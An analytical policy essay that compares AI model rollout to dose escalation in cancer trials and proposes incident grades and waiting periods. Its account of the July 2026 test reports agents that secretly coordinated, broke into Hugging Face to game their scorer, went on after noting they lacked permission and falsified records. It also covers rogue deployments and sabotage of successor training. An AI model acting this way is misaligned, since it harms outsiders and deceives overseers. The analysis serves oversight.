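Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, desks and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian account of the announcement (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

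Redaction limited what the first large study from inside Anthropic could make public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that their access had some limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

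Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, a much broader right than the categories it described in October. The work had started in August, so an older agreement may have applied. Readers learn what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. Outside review can still be useful when some of the evidence is secret, and the board of independent experts in the CC-3 trial also sees data that the public doesn't. But its value then depends heavily on the reviewers' independence.

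Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets these criteria fairly comfortably. Bot Mutiny reports that it took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Accenture is a harder case, because it makes money by helping businesses deploy AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Anthropic is in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face,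 which another developer's agents have already attacked.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its May review concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. A review that late can improve the next decision but can't protect the people already exposed. Embedded evaluators might be quicker, but they would still resemble the CC-3 trial's independent board more than its first patient, because their main job is to watch other people's exposure.

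### Selected customers and trusted access

Of these groups, customers with early access are the closest to a normal cohort. They use the model for real work, with messy files and impatient colleagues, so they find faults that a controlled test would miss. But because developers choose them carefully, they are a poor guide to misuse and to harm among vulnerable people. Their consent also doesn't cover everyone the model affects. If a bank tries a new model on its fraud alerts, the bank has consented, but the account holders whose cards the model wrongly blocks have not.

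Trusted access is a different arrangement, even when the same customers take part. For example, OpenAI has a permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for security professionals, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifier guards, which are programs that block dangerous requests. These people receive a higher dose than the public, and may keep receiving it long after general release. The developer can learn from them what the model can do for a skilled professional, but very little about whether the public version's safeguards work, since trusted users have no need to break them.

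The case for trusted access is that defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model, which was also the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It relies on vetting, which checks a person but can't ensure that only that person uses the account. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which let software use a model. That key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Losing a key to a permissive hacking model would be much more serious, and the first sign of the theft might be an attack on somebody outside the programme.

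### Whether internal deployment is the safe first step

The main argument for starting with staff is that the company keeps more control. Because everything happens on its own systems, it can record what the model does, identify whoever misuses it and withdraw it quickly without breaking a contract. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. A company can also widen internal access gradually. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened monitoring. Anthropic will also experiment with a two-week wait before using frontier models to train other models.

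A model may have more power inside the company than it will ever have outside. A customer's agent can wreck the customer's files, but an agent that helps with AI research may be able to change the code that trains its successor, or run the tests that are supposed to show whether the successor is safe. For this reason, Anthropic expects in its current Responsible Scaling Policy that the near-term risk of sabotage will lie mainly with systems that major AI companies use extensively in their own work. It also acknowledges that internal tools can have fewer restrictions than its products. If such sabotage succeeded, the first people exposed would notice nothing, and the harm would appear later, in another model, among people who had never used the first one.

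METR studied whether internal agents at the four companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. It did not report finding such a deployment, but the break-in at Hugging Face came out of an internal test four months later.

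Internal use of a model can also speed up work on the next one, an effect with no parallel in a drug trial. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. But if even the lower figures are right, the next model will arrive sooner because of a long internal stage meant to protect the public from the current one.

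Much of the disagreement arises because "internal deployment" covers very different levels of access. An employee who asks a new model questions in a chat window makes a good first user. Running a thousand copies of the same model with permission to change training code is a higher dose than anything a customer receives. A cautious developer would start with chat, move to agents working on copies of files in a sandbox, and grant access to real research systems late, possibly after some outside customers have used the model. Companies have a strong reason to resist that order, because early use helps them most in research.

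Outsiders also learn about internal use after it has begun. If Anthropic deploys a model internally between two Risk Reports, it promises to discuss in the next report how it made the decision and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Even when an internal model is unusually risky, Anthropic can take up to 30 days after recognising the risk to provide a separate analysis. By contrast, the safety review committee in the CC-3 trial meets before the next dose is given.

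### The OpenAI dismissals

A patient who feels ill after an infusion has every reason to tell the doctor, but an employee who sees something dangerous may have to weigh reporting it against keeping a job. The most public test of this came in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Chan reports that it gave no further details.

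The researchers set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company.

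The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that holds model weights and details of unfixed security flaws needs rules about what employees can share outside it, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without making the breach worse. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The three researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If colleagues can't tell which conversation with an outside evaluator led to Korbak's dismissal, careful ones will probably talk to evaluators less, and evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less.

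Anthropic has written down several protections for staff. Employees can report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full, so many people could challenge a misleading public version. These protections are the company's own promises, and they don't let employees share confidential material with whomever they like. Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly fills that gap by encouraging staff to share information with the embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. Such explicit permission might have prevented at least part of the argument over whether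 Korbak was doing his job.

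## Which harms should halt escalation

When an employee or evaluator reports that something has gone wrong, someone has to decide whether it is bad enough to halt escalation. In a drug trial, that decision depends largely on the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity. Investigators write the definition before the first patient is treated, because people who want a drug to succeed can find reasons to discount almost any side effect afterwards. AI companies have published detailed definitions of dangerous abilities, but much less about which actual harms would make them stop.

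### The parts of the clinical definition

A definition like the one in the CC-3 trial first sets out which kinds of event can count. Investigators usually start with every unwanted medical event and then list exceptions, such as hair loss or growth of the cancer itself.

The next element is severity. Cancer doctors grade it with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, which the US National Cancer Institute publishes. A grade 1 event is mild and needs no treatment. Grade 2 is moderate and may stop the patient from shopping or cooking. Grade 3 is severe and often means a hospital stay, but is not immediately life-threatening. Grade 4 is life-threatening and needs urgent treatment. Grade 5 is death. Each side effect has its own criteria so that two doctors will grade the same patient alike. For diarrhoea, up to three extra bowel movements a day is grade 1, and seven or more is grade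 3.

Doctors then rate how likely it is that the drug caused the event (its attribution), commonly as unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable or definite. A rating of "possible" is usually enough for the event to count, because a small trial can rarely prove what caused a symptom and the disease produces many of the same symptoms as the drug. The event must also begin within the observation window.

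The target rate is the share of patients who may have such an event before the dose counts as too high. Cancer trials usually set it between 25% and 33%.

### Abilities, broken safeguards and harm

People debating when to stop AI development often conflate a dangerous capability shown in a test, a failure of safeguards, and an event that harms someone. Company policies mostly rely on the first two. In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. The typical condition is that a dangerous capability appears before adequate safeguards are ready, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Anthropic defines its current thresholds mainly by what a model could do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. One of these thresholds also depends on use, because it applies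 to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

A dangerous capability is a warning sign, like a high level of a drug in the blood. A trial protocol can cap the blood level at a figure derived from animal studies and stop escalation when patients reach it, even if they all feel well. AI developers have a stronger reason to act on warning signs, since nobody should wait for an attack with a biological weapon before deciding that a model makes such attacks too easy. A developer that halts because of a worrying test result should be able to resume once its safeguards match the capability, but after a harmful event it should first have to find out why the safeguards it trusted did not prevent the harm.

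A failure of safeguards is harder to classify, though comparing it to a common side effect of chemotherapy helps somewhat. Many chemotherapy drugs destroy neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. A patient with fewer than 500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood has a grade 4 toxicity even without symptoms, because an ordinary infection could be fatal. Many protocols count the low reading as dose-limiting only if it lasts more than about a week or comes with a fever.

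A jailbreak, or an agent's escape from its sandbox, also removes a defence, possibly before anyone has been harmed. Whether it should count as a toxicity depends on what the defence was preventing and how long it stays broken. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write insulting poems hardly matters, but one that gives the public the full hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra should count if the developer can't fix it within days.

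Some events can be both safeguard failures and harmful events. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Each was a safeguard failure, and any that deceived a real person or damaged real software would also be a harmful event, even though it began in a test.

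### When the dangerous ability is the useful one

The therapeutic window is the range of doses high enough to work and low enough to avoid unacceptable harm. *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, explains that this window is narrow for traditional chemotherapy and wider for many newer drugs.

Hacking ability is more like chemotherapy. The skill that lets a model find a flaw in a hospital's network helps both the hospital's security staff and an extortionist. If a developer treated the skill as the toxicity, it would have to halt escalation whenever the model got better at work many customers want. Defining toxicity by harm avoids this and lets the developer widen the therapeutic window with safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do by reserving its more permissive version of Astra for approved professionals. Some abilities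 may have no usable window for the general public. Detailed help with making a pandemic virus would benefit very few honest users, and a single misuse could outweigh that benefit.

Oncology's move from the maximum tolerated dose to the optimal dose is a further warning for AI developers. The 3+3 rule doesn't consider whether a drug works, and the trials that use it follow patients for much less time than they will later spend on the drug. AACR cites a report that nearly half the patients in late-stage trials of one class of targeted drugs needed lower doses because of side effects. A company that keeps widening an agent's permissions until something goes wrong would repeat the mistake. An agent that books meetings needs access to a calendar but doesn't need to run code, even if tests suggest that it could do so safely.

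Some trial teams use a clinical utility index to choose an optimal dose. They pick the outcomes that matter, give each a weight, score every dose and compare the totals. This table applies the same method to an office agent, with invented scores out of ten.

| Setting | Usefulness | Safety | Total, equal weights | Total, 90% weight on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
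| Acts after approval | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Acts alone | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

The most permissive setting ranks first only when safety has very little weight. AACR describes a team of stakeholders who choose the weights together. An AI company that chose the weights alone would earn money from its model's usefulness while outsiders bore much of the risk.

### A definition for AI

For an AI model, the kind of event that halts escalation could be any unauthorised action by the model, or any misuse it materially assisted, that harms people, property, computer systems or legal rights. As in a drug trial, the developer would list exceptions beforehand, such as damage to a simulated network or lost work that a user can restore from a backup in minutes.

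Attributing a harm to a model requires a baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* considers how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. The previous step is a better baseline for deciding whether to escalate, which means asking whether the harm would have happened with the earlier model, narrower permissions or fewer users. When an agent acts on its own, a "possible" causal link should be enough, because the developer usually has detailed logs and can investigate. That standard would be too loose for misuse, because a chatbot with a billion users has possibly played some part in an enormous number of crimes. A "probable" link seems more workable in those cases.

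A harm's onset should be the date it began, even if the developer notices it much later. Otherwise a company with poor monitoring would record fewer toxicities than one with good monitoring.

The severity scale below is the author's own illustration, and no company or regulator uses it.

| Grade | In a cancer trial | In an AI incident | Effect on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, no treatment | A model breaks a limit without affecting anyone's work or property | Record it and look for repeats |
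| 2 | Moderate, simple treatment | Damage that the developer or a consenting user can repair as routine work | Make the next step smaller |
| 3 | Severe, often a hospital stay | Outsiders suffer an intrusion, a serious loss or an injury from which they can recover | Halt until the developer has found and fixed the cause |
| 4 | Life-threatening | Lives are in danger, an essential service stops, or a dangerous model runs where its developer can't shut it down | Halt, and return to the last safe step |
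| 5 | Death | One or more people die | As for grade 4, with an outside inquiry before any restart |

A scale designed for individual patients has no grade above the death of one person. For AI, an incident that kills one person and one that kills a thousand would both be grade 5, so the record also needs the number of people affected. Similarly, an intrusion at one company and an intrusion at 500 companies are both grade 3 under this wording, though the second is worse.

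### Reportable incidents in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, either from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers must report an incident to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

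The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches. It gives companies two days to file a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining harms.

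Both definitions specify a kind of event, a level of severity and some causal link to the model, as a dose-limiting toxicity does. But neither sets a target rate or requires the developer to stop anything. They are closer to the rule that sponsors of drug trials must report unexpected serious reactions to regulators, within seven days if fatal or life-threatening and within 15 if not. Cancer trials have that reporting duty and also define dose-limiting toxicities. OpenAI similarly separates responding to incidents from reporting them. Its incident response plan uses broader definitions than the law's, and staff check separately whether an incident is legally reportable. Its framework requires them to determine severity but gives no grades, so an outsider can't predict how the company would respond to a given harm.

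### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and hoped to find data at Hugging Face that would show how it worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company could redact their account, but they say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

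The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, but did not affect its products or customer data.

On the scale above, this is a grade 3 event because a company that had not agreed to take part suffered a real intrusion but could recover. It could arguably be grade 4, because the agents gained control over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure and OpenAI's security team did not detect them until 19 July, more than a week after the attack began. But no essential service stopped, and OpenAI was able to shut the agents down once it knew about them.

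The attack can be attributed to the models about as definitely as such judgements allow, because the investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning. It is harder to say which part of the dose was too high, because both the model and the test conditions contributed. An internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI later found that running the models with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

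A trial that counts every event the drug may have caused would count this attack. An error of administration, such as a nurse leaving out a protective medicine, would not fully explain it. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some continued after reasoning that they had no permission. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the fault was not limited to one experimental model.

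Lower-grade events had come first. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, which would be grade 1. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which would be grade 2. In the CC-3 trial, a grade 2 event is enough to end the fast single-patient steps. OpenAI repaired the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing by 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. The people who led the repair had not understood the significance of what their colleagues saw in May. Under a rule that grade 2 events shrink the next step, OpenAI would have had to restart with far fewer agents, even if no one understood the cause.

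The break-in also exposes gaps in the legal definitions. It injured nobody and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so under SB 53 only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. The agents falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, but they did it to fool the automated scorer, and they were in a test, although one designed to measure hacking. The European category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the rules are written around models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was never a product.

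OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored this work one workload at a time, and quarantined the weights of the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a later two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Staff who receive a top-priority alert should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

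Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have halted training for two weeks because of the harm alone, or only because it was also concerned about Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level of cyber risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A written definition of harm, separate from the capability threshold, would have made the reason for the halt clear.

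OpenAI seems to have applied a stricter standard since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. If nobody outside OpenAI was harmed, this was a grade 1 event, milder than the outage after which OpenAI resumed testing in July.

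### Why the usual target rate cannot carry over

A cancer patient accepts a 25% to 33% chance of a severe side effect because the drug may prolong their life and doctors can treat most of these side effects. Hugging Face had not accepted any such risk in exchange for a benefit. The percentage is also calculated per patient, and AI has no equally clear unit to count. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. A 25% limit on harmful agents would have allowed OpenAI to escalate after one of the most serious AI incidents so far. Counting the whole round of testing as one unit would instead give a rate of 100%.

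A rate of 25% would also be absurdly high given the volume of use. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* reports that by March 2026 OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions by its internal agents. About 1,000 sessions produced moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and none produced an alert at the highest level. Even if there were only ten million sessions, that is one alert in 10,000, while a 25% rate would have meant 2.5 million alerts.

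For events of grade 3 and above, the European rule for healthy volunteers is a better model because it stops dosing after a single serious reaction. Rates are still useful for the lower grades. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. That count is hard to interpret without the number of runs behind it and the count at the previous step. With both, a developer could detect quite small changes. If one step produced 1,000 moderate alerts and the next produced 1,100 in the same number of sessions, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

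This calculation assumes that the alerts are independent, but the July alerts were not, because agents recruited one another. A developer would have to count a linked group of agents as one event and record its size separately.

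## How long to observe before the next step

A harm can stop escalation only if someone finds it before the next step. The CC-3 investigators could base the wait between patients on how quickly the harm they feared most would appear. AI developers know far less about how soon a new model's problems appear. The waiting periods that Anthropic and others proposed in 2026 range from ten days to nine months.

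### How drug trials set the window

Investigators consider how long the drug stays in the body. Its half-life is the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half, so about 3% remains after five half-lives. A tablet with a half-life of six hours is almost gone after 30 hours, so watching the sentinel participant for a day or two covers most of its direct effects. An antibody with a half-life of three weeks takes more than three months to clear.

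How long to observe depends on the expected harm as much as on the drug. An allergic reaction to an infusion usually begins within minutes or hours. With many chemotherapy drugs, white blood cell counts reach their lowest point a week or two after the dose and take another week or two to recover. This is one reason investigators in cancer trials usually observe each cohort for a treatment cycle of three or four weeks. Immunotherapy can cause inflammation months after treatment, and radiotherapy can scar tissue years later.

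An observation window long enough for a single dose can be too short for repeated doses. In 2016, investigators in Rennes, France, tested the drug BIA 10-2474 in healthy volunteers. Single doses of up to 100 mg had caused no serious harm. In a group taking 50 mg a day, one man fell ill on the evening of the fifth day. Staff gave the other five their sixth dose the next morning, before they understood how ill he was. He died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

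### Counting people who are still under observation

A trial with a six-month window will be very slow if it waits for every patient to finish it. In 2000 the statisticians Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell adapted the continual reassessment method so that patients could count before their windows ended. In their version, the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM), a patient who has gone t days of a T-day window without a dose-limiting toxicity counts as t/T of a patient, and one who has had such a toxicity counts in full.

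At a single dose, let p be the probability of a toxicity within the window. If k patients have had one, and the others have weights w₁ to wₘ, the likelihood of the results is:

L(p) = p^k × (1 − w₁p)(1 − w₂p)…(1 − wₘp)

Suppose six patients have started a 28-day window. One has had a toxicity, two have finished without one, and three have reached day 14 without one, so those three each have a weight of 0.5. The toxicity risk p that makes these results most likely is about 23%. Leaving out the three unfinished patients would give one in three, or 33%, and counting them as having finished without a toxicity would give one in six, or 17%. The full method replaces the single p with a curve that links every dose to its risk.

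The weight t/T assumes that a toxicity is equally likely on every day of the window. If toxicities tend to come late, the method gives too much weight to the early days, and investigators who enrol patients quickly may raise the dose too soon.

AI developers can enrol people much faster than any hospital, but more users can't make up for a short observation period. Suppose a developer gives a model to a million people on one day, sets a 60-day window and finds no harm after three days. If each user is weighted by the fraction of the window completed, 3/60, together they count as 50,000 people who completed it without harm. But if the harm needs a month of use to develop, perhaps because errors have to build up in an agent's stored memory, those million users have provided no evidence about it.

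### How soon a model's problems appear

The window for an AI model has to cover the time until a problem occurs, plus the time people need to notice it and work out how serious it is. With few documented cases, any curve for the total delay is a guess. The simplest assumption is that a problem which hasn't yet surfaced has the same chance of surfacing each day. If half of all problems surface within m days, the share that surfaces by day t is:

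share found = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

This table gives the result for three possible medians.

| Window | Median of 7 days | Median of 60 days | Median of 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| 28 days | 94% | 28% | 10% |
| 60 days | Over 99% | 50% | 21% |
| 90 days | Over 99% | 65% | 29% |
| 270 days | Over 99% | 96% | 65% |

Two weeks is a reasonable window for problems that usually appear within days, such as an agent deleting files, but it is too short for problems that take a median of 60 days to appear. A developer would have to wait about 259 days to catch 95% of those.

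OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is one real example of these delays. About seven weeks passed between the first sighting of an agent's improvised message board in late May and the detection of the attack on Hugging Face on 19 July. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, OpenAI disclosed the trouble only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied. The three argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are not neutral, but METR's investigation supports the basic sequence.

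If OpenAI had started a 14-day window when its team saw the message board, the window would have closed in mid-June, weeks before the attack. A 60-day window would have closed in late July, after the security team had detected the attack. One incident can't establish a median delay. Much of the delay in this case was due to people, so the better monitoring OpenAI has since installed might justify a shorter window for this kind of harm.

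*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and spent about three weeks evaluating it. At the time, this was apparently the longest documented access for any recent model. The UK's AI Security Institute had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

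Four weeks may be enough to test whether a model can break into a network, because any such ability is present from the first day. Four weeks is much less likely to show how the model behaves after three months of office use. A careful developer would need to test the model first and then observe it in limited use, as drug developers finish laboratory work before they start observing patients.

### The pace of new models

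An observation window also has to fit in the time between one model and the next. Claude Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's two Astra models were less than four months apart.

With a new model every 75 days, a 60-day observation window would leave 15 days to study the findings before the next release. A 90-day window would still be open when the next model arrived. People would then be using both models, and investigators might struggle to tell which one had caused a harm that developed slowly.

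Faster progress makes it harder to choose how long to observe. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the estimate is right, 60 days now produce about as much progress as 120 days did then. But faster research at the company doesn't mean that users discover slow harms twice as fast. An observation window of the same length therefore allows larger steps than before, while a window shortened to keep the steps the same size would catch fewer problems.

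### Proposals for a waiting period

The most prominent proposal, from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is a law that would bar developers from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

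Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Other uses, including safety research, can go ahead.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) proposes the broadest restriction on internal use. The developer would send an auditor the hash of a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model's weights saved during or after training. The hash is a short fingerprint of those exact weights. The developer would then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. Wang suggests starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those involving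 swarms of agents, long tasks and memory, are harder to find quickly.

Wang's rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A minimum capability threshold would exempt harmless models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

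The developer could keep training the same weights during the wait. Wang considered blocking the next checkpoint's training as well, but decided that developers would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. Ideas for better training methods would also accumulate during the delay, and the developer could then use them all at once.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggest a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research and development. This would slow research and delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its own aims.

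The table shows when each waiting period starts and what it blocks. Amodei's definition does not specify a starting point, but Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, treat the end of training as the start.

| Proposal | Length | Clock starts | What the wait blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | At the end of training | Research to make future models more capable |
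| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Probably at the end of training | Improving the capabilities of future frontier models |
| Wang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When the developer files the hash | All internal use except safety testing |
| Lifland and colleagues | Perhaps nine months | At the end of training | All AI research and development |

All of these observation windows can start before public release, which is sensible if the danger begins inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that using a powerful model internally can pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing its weights can, because someone might steal them. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public unless the developer also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which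 Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. Such a delay protects outsiders from misuse, but it can still leave the company's researchers free to use the model to build the next one.

Wang's rule would be the easiest to check, because almost any internal use outside safety testing would break it. Under the narrower rules, someone has to decide what counts as capability research. An engineer might use a new model to fix software that both the product and training teams rely on, and an auditor could reasonably classify that work either way.

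The proposals also differ from a clinical window in that their waits can overlap. If a developer under Wang's rule filed a checkpoint every week with a ten-day wait, the first would clear after ten days and another would clear every week after that. Staff would get each model ten days late, but as often as before. In the CC-3 trial, every new dose adds another 21 days.

### How much time a waiting period buys

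Gould and Bostock estimated the effect of Amodei's proposal using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had argued in September that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would add less time than that.

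The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A simple calculation, much cruder than their model, shows the effect. If the old model lets researchers work at speed u and the new one at speed v, a wait of L days delays the next generation by:

delay = L × (1 − u/v)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets research back 30 days. If it adds only 10%, the delay is about five and a half days. The delay recurs with each generation, so four generations that each doubled the speed would bring it to 120 days. These figures hold as long as each wait ends before the next generation is ready.

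Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect on two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These figures are close to Gould and Bostock's, but both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so Lifland's don't provide independent support.

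Lifland assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, and called this assumption generous. If a company had to wait only after major new models, it could still use minor upgrades immediately, and the delay would be shorter.

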